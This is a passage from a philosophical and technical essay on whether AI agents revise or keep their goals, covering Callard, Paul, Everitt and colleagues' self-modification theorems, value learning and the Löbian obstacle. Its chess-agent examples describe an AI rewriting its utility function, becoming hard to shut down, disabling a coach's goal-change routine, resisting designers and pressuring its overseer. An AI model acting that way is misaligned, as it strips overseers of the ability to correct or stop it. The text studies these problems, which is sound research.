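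If the city told the advice agent to specialize in one kind of help, the agent could choose housing disputes, come to care about tenants keeping their homes, and go on caring after the city withdrew the instruction. Many other specialties would have satisfied the instruction equally well, so the agent needs another standard for choosing among them. Schmidtz argues that unchosen ends, such as the wish to be good at what one does, provide a fairly stable one. He accepts a version of Harry Frankfurt's point that nobody can ask what to care about without already caring about something.

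Some changes that Schmidtz counts as rational are still drift, much like adopting a goal in return for a marketer's payment. He suggests that he may have nurtured his love of writing partly because he knew that loving to write can bring rewards, such as a job at a research university. The prospect of a job is not evidence that writing deserves devotion. Likewise, Kate's choice is a reasoned revision only to the extent that she judged surgery worth devoting her career to. If the advice agent chose housing disputes only because it had to choose something, its new concern for tenants came about by drift.

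### Reasons that an agent only partly grasps

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who cannot yet make a judgment like Kate's. A student who takes a music class for an easy grade understands her reason completely, but one who takes it in order to love music knows that whatever she can now say in music's favour falls short of its real value. Callard calls the second student's reason *proleptic*, meaning that it stands in for a better reason she expects to grasp later. Her effort is justified by the value she eventually learns to appreciate, which she does not derive from her old values.

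Some people ring the advice line and ask for nothing. Experienced volunteers stay on the line and call this help, although by the agent's own measure nothing has improved when the caller hangs up. The agent could suspect that its measure is wrong. It could take such calls, accept the volunteers' corrections and eventually learn to tell a good call from a bad one. Callard could count this as revision from the beginning, even though the agent cannot at first state the reason it is acting on.

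A recruit to a cult might describe himself in the same words, and his later approval would prove as little as a brainwashed agent's. The agent differs from the recruit, if at all, in whether it could find out that there was nothing to learn. It is aspiring if it would give up the silent calls after a year that taught it nothing, but it has begun to drift if it would count any later state of mind as success. Too much suspicion can also do harm. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper on how AI systems affect human values, treats preventing a legitimate change as a failure, along with causing an illegitimate one.

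### Changes that nobody can assess beforehand

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) presents the hardest case for all these accounts. Someone offers you the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted love their new lives and tell you that no human could understand what it is like. You can't imagine the experience, and the bite will also change what you care about. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. In both cases you can't weigh the options in the usual way, because you don't know how valuable one of them would be to you, and because it is unclear whether your present or your future preferences should count.

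Suppose engineers offer the advice agent an upgrade that would make it feel its callers' distress, and every upgraded copy recommends it. The agent can't decide by specifying what helping means, because it can't tell whether what it will then want to do will still count as help. If it asks whether the upgrade coheres with its ends, it gets one answer from the ends it has and another from the ends it would have. Schmidtz allows a student to choose philosophy because she expects to come to see it as good in itself, but the same expectation would support accepting the vampire's bite. Callard answers that people become parents gradually, learning to care as they go, but this is less useful to an agent whose upgrade takes effect overnight.

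Paul suggests choosing on the basis of whether you want to discover what the new life would be like. This gives some people a reason they can act on, but not an agent with no interest in discovery. Unlike a prospective parent, an artificial agent can upgrade a copy of itself and watch what the copy does. If the copy's callers keep their homes more often, the agent can approve of the upgrade by its present standards without relying on the copy's enthusiasm. The test would miss anything valuable only by the new standards, but it would at least show how the upgraded agent behaves. If the agent has no experiences, it need not wonder what the upgrade would feel like, though it still has to decide whose preferences count.

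### A 2024 experiment on stepping back

On each of these accounts, deliberation needs material, such as a vague end, several ends in tension or a sense of having missed something. An agent whose only end is to maximize the number of printed volumes has no such material, so the Humean dilemma fits it rather well. Language models have much more, because people instruct them in ordinary words to be helpful, honest and many other things.

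In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) described how ordinary planning might lead a language model to re-examine its goals. They treat a plan as a stack with the highest goal on top. The advice agent's stack might have helping people at the top, stopping an eviction below that, and searching one database of court decisions at the bottom. Long tasks require an agent to *step back*, which means dropping a strategy that isn't working and planning again from a higher level. Under their proposed *counterfactual priority change* criterion, an agent should step back when replanning from some level with its current information would change what it does next. An agent that applied this criterion at every level would examine its highest goals too. If it would give up those goals on examination, an improvement in its planning would suddenly make it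 misaligned.

The criterion explains how an agent drops a strategy better than how it drops a final goal. An agent can judge a strategy by the goal it serves, but it has no higher goal by which to judge its top goal, and the comparison in the researchers' pseudocode always keeps the top item in place. They liken the unstable agent to one that falsely believes its actions are on track to achieve its highest-level goals. If they are right, the goal its makers cared about was only a means, and giving it up is the kind of correction a Humean expects.

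Their evidence came from OpenAI models that are now several generations old. To measure stepping back, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations that could not be factored, told them to try factoring first, and interrupted at intervals to ask whether they should change method. GPT-4 became markedly more likely to favour a change shortly before it switched to the quadratic formula, roughly as the criterion predicts. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. However, different wordings of the question produced significantly different answers, and the researchers had to pick one arbitrarily. They also tested both models, along with GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, on a gambling task with three levers. GPT-3.5-turbo came last, but they saw no obvious trend with scale.

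The researchers measured preference instability using the card game Dominion. They drew six cards at random and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which card they preferred in each pair. When a model's answers formed a cycle, such as preferring card A to B, B to C, and C to A, the researchers asked whether it wanted to remove the cycle. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. Unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, it also chose to remove its cycles every time under all six wordings of the question.

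Lucassen and colleagues conclude in their abstract that preference instability increases with scale and capability. This is true only of the readiness to revise a preference on examination, since GPT-4's preferences were more consistent than the other model's. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers call their results very preliminary. The cards in Dominion are also means of winning. GPT-4's answers suggest that it would make its choice of means more consistent, which is weak evidence about what it would do with a final goal.

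### Experiments on stated values since then

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 come closer to values, but none seems to show a model examining one of its own values, giving it up for a reason and acting differently from then on. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models argued over who was to blame and sometimes changed their verdicts. The researchers looked for "inherited values", which a model invoked only after changing its verdict and which its opponent had invoked in the first round. Models that agreed on a verdict also tended to invoke more similar values. A model might invoke its opponent's values because the opponent gave it a good reason or because it was echoing the words in front of it. Counting how often a value appears in messages cannot distinguish the two. If the format of the debate shapes verdicts, as the title indicates, some of the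 change is probably drift.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tests whether models act on the values they state. For each scenario, a model marks which of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values its advice should encourage or discourage. It then advises the user twice, once immediately and once after four steps of written reasoning. The paper concludes that reasoning fails to align the models' actions with their stated values. But because the test compares the advice with the values stated at the start, a model that reconsidered and rejected one of them while reasoning would appear to have failed to follow it.

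*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) presents algorithms for making a large language model's judgments cohere. They implement a version of *reflective equilibrium*, John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they agree. The paper links the result to greater accuracy and truthfulness. Those are good measures for answers to factual questions, but a final goal cannot be checked against known correct answers, so greater accuracy does not show that the same procedure would improve an agent's ends.

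### Would general intelligence include the freedom to reject one's values?

Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that people could not build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) without enabling it to revise its ends. In *Existentialist Risk*, a 2024 interview with them, Blackman summarizes their view that whoever creates an AGI also gives it the intellectual capacity needed for freedom, including the freedom to reject the values it was given. In their own paper, Tubert and Tiehen argue that people can make what they call existential choices, which transform what a person most deeply values, and that human-like intelligence requires this capacity. Since an AGI would match people across all or many intellectual domains, they conclude that it would have this capacity too, and that nobody could guarantee that its values would stay aligned with those of its makers.

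The argument depends on whether rejecting one's deepest values is an intellectual ability or a fact about human motivation. A novelist can understand a miser well enough to write a convincing one without coming to love money. An AI might likewise understand every reason for abandoning its values and not be moved by any of them. According to a reader's summary of an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, advanced AIs will probably acquire philosophical capability by default, and the main challenge is making them disposed to use it in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. By Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity, an AI also has a reason not to use the ability against its own goals. Tubert and Tiehen can answer that people have the same reason and change anyway. They can also point out that if an AI is able to reject its values, there is no guarantee that it will keep them,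 even if it never uses that ability. That is true, but the risk could still be very small, so the lack of a guarantee does not show that alignment is impossible, which is how Blackman puts their conclusion.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Tubert and Tiehen, but an earlier dispute is related. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the usual case for existential risk from AI uses two different notions of intelligence. The claim that AI will escape human control depends on general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis depends only on instrumental intelligence, or skill in pursuing given goals. They conclude that the two claims cannot serve as premises of one argument. Häggström (2021) replied that the argument survives careful conceptual analysis. If Müller and Cannon are right that general intelligence goes beyond skill with means, that helps Tubert and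 Tiehen's case, but it does not show whether a generally intelligent agent would reject bad goals or good ones.

The forum post *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* raises the possibility that an AI's "real" values are the ones it would reach in its own reflective equilibrium. The AI could not then be sure that they match any human's. An existential choice, however, need not involve deliberation. If an agent chooses new values without seeing any reason to favour them, the change is drift even if the choice was free, and it could go in any direction.

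Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, propose supporting an AI's autonomy instead of trying to contain it. They build on Alan Turing's idea of "child machines" and describe a kind of parenting in which humans gradually reduce their control over a developing AGI. A city that treated its advice agent this way would have to decide, each time the agent revised its idea of help, whether the revision reflected learning or drift. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that guarding against harmful value drift requires a stance on which values are better, so the city would need its own view of what helps people.

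## A chess-playing agent that can rewrite its utility function

An agent that edits its own goal has to judge the edit before making it, and its judgment depends on how it scores its options. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analyzed this mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their example, a generally intelligent agent plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves such as "Knight F3" and gets back a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility function is the latest reward. The designer expects it to look for good moves, but it discovers that, because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, even when the agent loses.

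### Three ways to score the same command

In the formal model, each action at step *t* consists of a move and a choice of uₜ₊₁, the utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent keeps its current goal by choosing uₜ again. A utility function assigns each history of moves and observations a number between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these numbers over the future, multiplying by a factor γ (less than 1) for each step of delay, so no total can exceed 1/(1 − γ). A *policy* is the rule that picks an agent's next action from the history so far. Changing the utility function also changes the policy, because the later agent will do whatever scores best under the new function.

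An agent weighing such an action can judge the future by its current utility function or by the one it will have then. It can also predict its later moves from its current policy or from the policy it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues define three agents by these two choices. The *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. The *ignorant* agent judges by its current function and assumes that it will keep following its current policy, even after a change replaces that policy. The *realistic* agent also judges by its current function but predicts that it will follow the new policy.

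Suppose each step is a whole game, γ is 0.9, and the agent wins 60 per cent of its games while it is trying to win. The highest possible total is then 10. If the agent enters the command, it plays the current game properly but loses every later one, because it is no longer trying to win.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Predicts its moves from | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the command |
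|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future utility function | Either policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Current utility function | Current policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Current utility function | Future policy | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent counts a full point for every game after the command, because its new utility function will award one. The ignorant agent expects to win 60 per cent of its games with or without the command. The realistic agent foresees the losses that would follow the command and counts them as losses.

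The ignorant agent scores its options as though its policy would never change. Designers are likely to build one if they think of the agent as separate from its environment and unaffected by its own actions. But Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could score its options this way even if its world model includes self-modification.

### What each agent does, and why

Let H(π, h) be the value that a hedonistic agent assigns to following policy π after history h. Let u′ be the function that always returns 1, and π′ a policy that selects u′ at every step. By Theorem 14, for every policy π and every history h,

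H(π, h) ≤ H(π′, h) = 1/(1 − γ).

The proof is that no step can score more than 1, and π′ scores 1 at every step. This inequality does not depend on the agent's original goal, so the result would be the same for an agent that began by wanting to cure diseases. Hedonistic agents with access to such a command are therefore biased toward goals that are trivially easy to satisfy. Although the agent reaches its new goal by calculation, the change is still drift, because how easy a goal is to satisfy has no bearing on whether it is worth having.

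Once the chess agent has a perfect score, it only needs to prevent anyone from restoring the old function. In the worst case, according to Everitt and colleagues, it becomes a "survival agent" that cares only about continuing to enjoy its score and is hard to stop. They say it might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down, and they leave open the exact conditions for each outcome. Much depends on how u′ scores a future in which the agent is switched off. If u′ gives that future a score of 1 too, the agent gains nothing by surviving.

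Theorem 15 concerns the ignorant agent. Let I(π, h) be the value it assigns to a policy, and suppose that π and π* make the same move after h but install different policies for the next step. Then

I(π*, h) = I(π, h).

The agent predicts both futures from its current policy, and the model assumes that observations and utilities depend only on the moves, not on the modifications that accompany them. Both options therefore get the same value, and the ignorant chess agent has no reason to enter the command or avoid it. It might equally well install a policy that plays badly or damages its own circuits. Its changes are drift with no preferred direction, like the library agent's flipped sign, and it would allow them even if it had a complete description of the command.

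For the realistic agent, let R₁(h, a) be the value of action a after history h, judged by the original function u₁, and let πₜ be the policy in force at step *t*. Theorem 16 assumes that the first policy, π₁, is optimal by this standard. Then at every step, whatever the agent has observed,

R₁(h, πₜ(h)) = R₁(h, π₁(h)).

Every policy the agent adopts performs as well by its original goal as the original policy, π₁, would have. To prove this, suppose the agent is acting optimally at step *t* but installs a policy that would respond badly to some position on the board. The model gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so this response lowers the expected total utility. Keeping π₁ would have avoided the loss, which contradicts the assumption that the agent was acting optimally. The policy it installs must therefore also be optimal, and the same reasoning applies to that policy's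 choice of its own replacement.

The realistic chess agent refuses the command because its later self would stop winning. It may still rewrite its code to run faster, or adopt a policy that would play badly in positions it will never reach. It may also attack the chess program that sends its reward, since its original goal is the reward it receives and the theorem does not rule this out. Keeping the original goal therefore does not ensure that the agent does what its designer wanted, because the designer may have specified the wrong goal.

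The guarantee is also narrow. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well as measured by u₁, since that is what they maximize. In the model, the agent can make any modification at any time and knows exactly what each one will do. The guarantee does not cover an agent that makes small mistakes in predicting its later behaviour.

### Requiring a proof before each change

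*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) had already described an agent that reasons in the realistic way and also requires proof before changing its code. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a *proof searcher*. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and its rewards and costs. The proof searcher tests pairs of programs and proofs, looking for a proof that running the program now, and so rewriting the machine's code, will bring higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds one, the machine runs the program, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

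This procedure changes its code only after proving that switching now is better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search, so it doesn't automatically take the first small gain it finds. On the website Serious Science, Schmidhuber considers the worry that a later change might undo the good of an earlier one. He answers that the first change must be provably useful according to the present utility function, taking into account the later changes it could lead to.

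In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, Schmidhuber (2009) allows the machine to rewrite even its user-defined utility function if the rewrite passes the same test. A Gödel machine whose user wanted chess victories could enter the command only after proving that doing so would bring more victories, and it would find no such proof if its axioms were true.

The machine also has to pass up every improvement it cannot prove beneficial. Schmidhuber thinks this is no cause for worry, because humans cannot do much either if no proof exists. That seems too hasty, since engineers constantly adopt changes that have passed good tests but have not been proved beneficial. The restriction is tighter for changes to final goals, because the machine must prove that the change serves its old goal, and adopting a new goal will rarely be the best way to do that. Requiring proof creates another difficulty when the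 rewritten machine relies on proofs of its own.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a similar result without requiring the agent to find proofs. His agent follows a policy π* that selects, after each history, both an action and the policy for the next step. He assumes that γ is constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Under these assumptions, π* always selects itself (Proposition 4). No other policy can be strictly better, because it would have to do better after some observation, and π* already chooses the best available action and policy after every observation.

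Everitt and colleagues object that this shows only that *one* optimal policy leaves itself alone, which is true even of an ignorant agent. All modifications look equally good to an ignorant agent, so a rule against changing without a strict gain happens to protect it. Theorem 16 does not depend on such a rule. A realistic agent can break ties in any way, because options that tie in its calculation really are equally good by its original goal.

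### The agent resists its designers too

Everitt and colleagues write that the realistic agent will also resist designers who specified u₁ badly and want to replace it, for the same reason it refuses the command. A second problem arises with *value learning*, in which an agent learns what to value while it operates. If the learning works by changing u₁, a realistic agent will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that does not learn, a point they take from Soares. Designers also often make a learning system explore by trying unpromising actions now and then, in case its picture of the world is wrong. These trials usually lower the agent's expected score, so it may modify itself to stop making them.

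Suppose a chess club buys the realistic agent to play against its juniors. The agent starts with the goal of winning, but the club has installed a routine that will ask the coach whether to change this goal to giving instructive games, and will make the change if she says yes. She seems equally likely to say yes or no. Against juniors, the agent wins every game it tries to win, but only 40 per cent of the games it plays as lessons. If it leaves the routine on, it expects to win 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 of its games. If it disables the routine, it expects to win them all, so it does this before the coach can be consulted.

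This agent does not drift, but it also cannot revise its goal through reasoning. If winning is the wrong goal by the club's reflective values, or by the agent's own, the agent will still keep that goal.

### A goal that refers to what the agent will learn

The proposed way out is to write the learning into the goal. In Dewey's version, published in 2011, the agent has a pool of possible utility functions, as Hibbard explains, and gives each a probability that depends on what it has observed. It can then score a history h by

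U(h) = P(u₁ | h) × u₁(h) + P(u₂ | h) × u₂(h) + …

New evidence changes the probabilities, and the agent's particular aims change with them, but U itself stays the same. The results above give the agent no reason to protect its present beliefs. Hibbard explains that his agent learns a better model of its environment from its history, rather than choosing one by predicting how much utility it would bring. In Dewey's design, the agent also learns from its history whether to win or to teach, instead of having the answer written into its goal.

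At the club, the agent's fixed goal would now be to play as the coach wants. Suppose she is equally likely to want wins or lessons. If she wants wins, a game played to win is worth 1 and a lesson is worth 0.4. If she wants lessons, a lesson is worth 1 and a game played to win is worth 0.2. An agent that never consults her does best by giving lessons, which are worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 on average. An agent that consults her can always play the way she wants and score 1.

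| Goal | Expected score per game with the routine on | With the routine off |
|---|---|---|
| Win, until learning replaces this goal | 0.7 | 1 |
| Play as the coach wants, which learning reveals | 1 | 0.7 |

The same motive for preserving a goal now leads the agent to protect the learning routine instead of disabling it.

In a related design by Hibbard, the utility function contains a description, and the agent must find what fits it in a model of the world that it learns for itself. For example, if the function returns 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, the agent must work out who John Smith is and what it means for him to be healthy. As its model improves, the agent might recommend a different treatment while its goal stays the same. If nothing in the model fits the description, the agent fails or keeps looking. The description could also fit the wrong thing, which the agent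 would then pursue just as steadily.

A goal can refer to reflection in the same way. An agent could aim at whatever its makers would want for it after idealization, or at whatever it would itself want, and treat its present aims as estimates of that. If it decided that readable texts matter more than volumes, it would be improving its estimate. Its final goal would not have changed, so a Humean could accept the whole process. But the agent's behaviour could look much like the reasoned revisions that Richardson and Schmidtz describe.

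The goal still has to specify which reflection counts. If it counts anything the agent comes to want by any route, the agent can enter the command to make itself want nothing in particular, then satisfy that want perfectly. It is then a hedonistic agent again, and Theorem 14 applies. If the goal counts the result of only one process, Theorem 16 applies to that process, and the agent will guard it as firmly as it once guarded winning. If the club concludes that the coach was the wrong person to consult, the agent will resist that correction too.

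An agent that learns from the coach can also pressure her. Whether it gains by doing so depends on how it updates its probabilities. Suppose it treats her wishes as already settled and her answers as evidence of them. Averaged over the answers she might give, its later probability for each possibility then equals its present one, so it cannot expect to shift the result in the direction it prefers. An answer it has forced from her is worthless as evidence. But if the agent accepts her recorded answer however it was obtained, it gains by getting her to say that any legal game will do. The designers have to exclude such pressure, much as Brandt excluded prestige and reward from his cognitive psychotherapy. They also have to decide the order in which the agent considers things, because the same true accounts can leave an agent with different goals when considered in a different order.

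The value of asking shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If it is 99 per cent sure that the coach wants wins, it can play to win without asking and expect a score of 0.992. Asking would raise this to 1, so it should stop asking once the penalty for a question is more than 0.008 a game. That is sensible if the agent reached 99 per cent by a sound rule, but if the rule was faulty, it stops listening when the club most needs it to listen.

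Designers could make the agent uncertain about the process as well, by giving it several processes and a probability for each. It would then need a rule for weighing them, and it would protect that rule. The agent always uses some standard that it does not revise, so value learning moves the problem to the choice of process. This is probably still worthwhile, because a club may well be able to identify its coach even if it could never write down everything that makes a game instructive. The agent can then correct mistakes about instructive games by asking her, though not mistakes in the rule for asking.

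### Does rationality require an agent to care about later games?

Hibbard's agent, the Gödel machine and the realistic agent all judge the future by their current goal, which leads them to preserve it. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that means-rationality does not require this. Defenders of goal preservation cannot reply that abandoning a good goal violates ends-rationality, because their argument is supposed to hold for agents with any final goal, including agents that never ask whether their goals are worth having.

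At step *t*, the agent wants to win, plays a strong move and enters the command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. At the next step, any move suits the new function. The agent never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. It may have had no reason to enter the command, and the argument does not imply that it will. The conclusion is therefore weaker than Theorem 14, under which a hedonistic agent gains from the change.

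A common view of means-rationality seems to support Southan, Ward and Semler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes an agent that has an end, believes that some means is necessary for it, and does not intend the means. On the *wide-scope* view, rationality forbids only this combination, so the agent can intend the means, drop the end, or give up the belief. One objection is that these options do not seem equally rational. Someone who wants to pass an exam and dislikes studying should not simply stop believing that studying is necessary, and even giving up on the exam looks worse than studying. The objection has less force against the chess agent because, on the timing argument, it never had the forbidden combination of attitudes. Raz supports them in a different way in *Instrumental Rationality*, where he argues that adopting or having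 a goal does not itself provide a reason. If he is right, the agent's desire to win gives it no reason to keep that desire.

If the chess agent wants at step *t* to win later games, the critic who gave the blue wall example would say that it makes its mistake at that step. Southan, Ward and Semler answer that an agent normally should not deprive itself of the means it will need, but that the case is different when the means is the goal itself.

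A case about a will makes this exception hard to defend. A dying woman wants her niece to have her house and has left it to her in her will. She idly tears up the will, knowing that the house will now go to someone else. By then she will be dead and have no goals, so she will never fail at a goal she has at the time. But she still acts against her own wish when she tears up the will. If the absence of a goal at the time of failure does not excuse her, it is unclear why it should excuse the chess agent, whose command is just as certain to prevent what it wants. Southan, Ward and Semler can reply that the will is an ordinary means and the agent's goal is not, but they would then need to explain why that matters to someone who cares where the house goes.

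They have a better answer for goals that matter to an agent only while it has them. A commenter in the online discussion *to what degree do we have goals* would refuse to press a button that removed his desire for peace on earth. If he wanted heroin, though, he would gladly press one that removed that desire, and would consider the problem solved. A chess agent might want to win in the way he would want heroin, so that a defeat would matter to it only if it still wanted to win. If it wanted above all to avoid defeats while it still wanted to win, it would even have a reason to enter the command. With the numbers used earlier, this would reduce its discounted total of unwanted defeats from 4 to 0.4. People sometimes recommend wanting less for a similar reason.

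The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* mentions the suggestion that some tendency toward instrumental rationality is part of what it is to intend or desire anything. On that view, an agent that would do nothing to keep its later self playing to win hardly wants the later wins. But the suggestion requires only some tendency, and it allows for an agent that wants to win today's game and doesn't care about tomorrow's.

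Another reply draws on Tenenbaum's view, discussed by Andreou (2023), that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment during it. A writer who puts off her book every day may do nothing unreasonable on any given day and still end up, unreasonably, with no book. If that is possible, the chess agent may be irrational even if none of its steps is. The comparison is imperfect because the writer wants to finish the book the whole time, while the chess agent stops wanting to win. The two sides disagree about whether that difference matters.

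The case for goal preservation can be made without any claim about what reason requires. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the philosopher Totschnig, bases it on how an entity fixated on maximizing a utility function works, and Theorem 16 makes that claim precise. Keeping a goal can also be useful without being obligatory. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If it means making the goal's achievement more likely, the chess agent promotes winning by continuing to want it, whether or not it would be irrational to stop.

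Under the timing argument, an agent could be entirely means-rational and still let the coach replace its goal, which the club would welcome. But if the agent allows this only because it doesn't care what it will want later, it has no more reason to stop a bug in the interface from replacing the goal than to stop the coach. To treat the coach and the bug differently, it would have to care now about how its goals change.

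## An agent that cannot prove its successor trustworthy

The realistic chess agent keeps its goal because it knows exactly how it will play after each change. An agent that builds a more capable successor cannot know exactly how the successor will play. If it could work out all the successor's moves in advance, it would already be just as good at choosing moves. It therefore has to judge the successor from general facts about how the successor chooses. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that a theorem of logic makes this hard even in a very simple case.

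Suppose a software agent controls the signals at a railway junction, and its goal is to get trains through without a collision. It turns a signal green only after it has proved, from its axioms about track, trains and brakes, that no collision will follow. When it finds no proof, it leaves the signal red and the train waits. As traffic grows, the proofs become too long for the agent to find in time, so more trains wait. The agent could build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms but searches for proofs much faster. Building a successor is an action like any other, so the agent must first prove that it will not lead to a collision.

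Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that an agent design *tiles* if it approves successors with the same design, including the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. *Seeking Collaborators*, which describes a research project on the problem, gives a broader definition, in which a set of properties tiles if no self-modification will change them when both the predecessor and the successor have them.

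### Why ask for a proof?

Engineers would normally test the new version, but Yudkowsky (2013) explains in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* why he and Herreshoff studied proof instead. A system that modifies itself many times should not run an independent risk of catastrophe each time. A proof adds no such risk as long as its axioms are true, whereas a good average score on test problems always leaves some. He considers testing especially unsuitable for changes to the code that represents or interprets the goals.

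Yudkowsky grants that this kind of agent is very far from a realistic AI, but argues that someone who couldn't say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power would have no hope of designing a real chess program. One commenter replied that the Chinese economy and a chess program that adjusts its own weightings are also self-improving systems, and asked why the logical model should be more relevant. Yudkowsky answered that research has to start with some formalization, and that he would be interested in a paper on how one economy could build another while keeping the prices of intrinsic goods constant. His arguments give a good reason to study the model, but no evidence that the AI systems people build will face the same difficulty.

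### Löb's theorem and the missing step

Let T be the agent's proof system, which includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for "φ has a proof in T". The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T can prove φ itself. The argument uses a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → φ, or "if T proves L, then φ". Arithmetic allows such self-referring sentences.

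1. Suppose L has a proof. T can check the proof, so T also proves □L.
2. Since L is equivalent to □L → φ, T then proves φ.
3. T can follow steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
4. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 3, this means that T proves □L → φ.
5. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and by checking the proof it also proves □L.
6. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

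If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent T cannot prove □φ → φ. T therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The junction agent needs exactly the kind of statement that the theorem restricts. Let b be any clearance that the successor might give, and let Safe(b) mean that no collision will follow from it. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove

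successor gives b → □Safe(b),

because the successor acts only on proofs in T. To approve the successor, it has to prove

successor gives b → Safe(b).

The step between them is □Safe(b) → Safe(b). By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for each b that it can already prove safe. The agent could prove each b safe itself, but it wanted the successor to do that work. The *Löbian obstacle* is that the agent has no general proof covering every b the successor might clear.

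The obstacle would remain if the successor had no flaws. The agent could not approve even an exact copy of itself in this way, and it cannot prove in general that its own future clearances will be safe. An engineer who believes that T's axioms are true will expect all these clearances to be safe, but the agent may act only on what it can prove in T.

Löb's theorem assumes unlimited time and memory, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed. Limited resources alone therefore do not remove the problem.

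### Three generations of weaker logic

A stronger proof system can justify trust in a weaker one. Let T₀ be the weakest system that the engineers would trust to run the junction. Let T₁ be T₀ plus an axiom scheme that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the corresponding scheme for T₁. An agent that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, because it can infer "Safe(b)" from "T₁ proves Safe(b)".

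| Generation | Proof system | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| First | T₂ | One that uses T₁ |
| Second | T₁ | One that uses T₀ |
| Third | T₀ | None that uses T₀ or anything stronger |

Starting with T₁₀₀ would allow a hundred successors instead of two. Logicians can also define a system that includes every system in the sequence, but an agent using it would have to build a successor that uses some particular Tₙ, which would allow only n more successors.

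Each step down also reduces what an agent can prove. In one puzzle, a player fights a hydra that grows new heads whenever the player cuts one off, and the player always wins in the end. Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, can prove this for hydras of any given height but not for all heights at once. Adding the principle that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true makes the general proof possible. The third junction agent might have faster hardware than its grandparent, but it could prove less. It might be able to prove each timetable safe separately but not a rule covering all of them.

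### Workarounds within logic

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways for a line of successors to continue indefinitely without becoming weaker. One uses an endless sequence of systems, each of which trusts the next if a certain number does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. Any particular number is easy to check, and if set theory is consistent, every check succeeds and the agents can keep trusting their successors. But a system that could prove that all the checks succeed could also prove its own consistency, and would therefore be inconsistent. The systems in the sequence avoid this by proving that some check will fail, so an agent built this way can approve its successors only by believing that set theory contains a contradiction.

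The other workaround adds an unknown whole number k to the proof system. If k is greater than zero and the successor has proved a clearance safe for k steps, the agent may conclude that it is safe for k − 1 steps. Engineers can show from outside the system that it remains consistent however large k is, so they can count on safety for as many steps as they like. The agent does not know how large k is, and it is unclear what k would mean to it.

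Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say in their abstract that these methods only partially address the underlying puzzles. They also leave open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* denies that such devices are necessary. It argues that an agent must already believe, outside its formal logic, that the logic is sound, since otherwise it could not confidently act on its own proofs. That belief applies equally to other agents' proofs, so the agent can trust its successor. This works for a successor that only sets signals. But a successor that also builds successors must act on the same belief, so the first agent has to trust a reasoner that uses the logic *plus* the belief in its soundness. The first agent's belief covered only the logic, so it needs a further belief to trust the combination, which puts it back in the descending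 chain.

### Reasoning about a smarter mind

The *Vingean principle*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is the restriction that an agent cannot predict its successor's exact actions. Much of this work took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on *Vingean reflection*, an agent's reasoning about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent than it is. Fallenstein and Soares argue that formal models should respect the principle and that the usual expected utility framework does not. In that framework, an agent calculates the value of building a successor by working out what the successor would do in each situation, as the chess agent did. An agent can avoid this by using proofs to reach general conclusions such as "the successor clears no train without a proof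 of safety", although Löb's theorem limits what the agent can infer from them.
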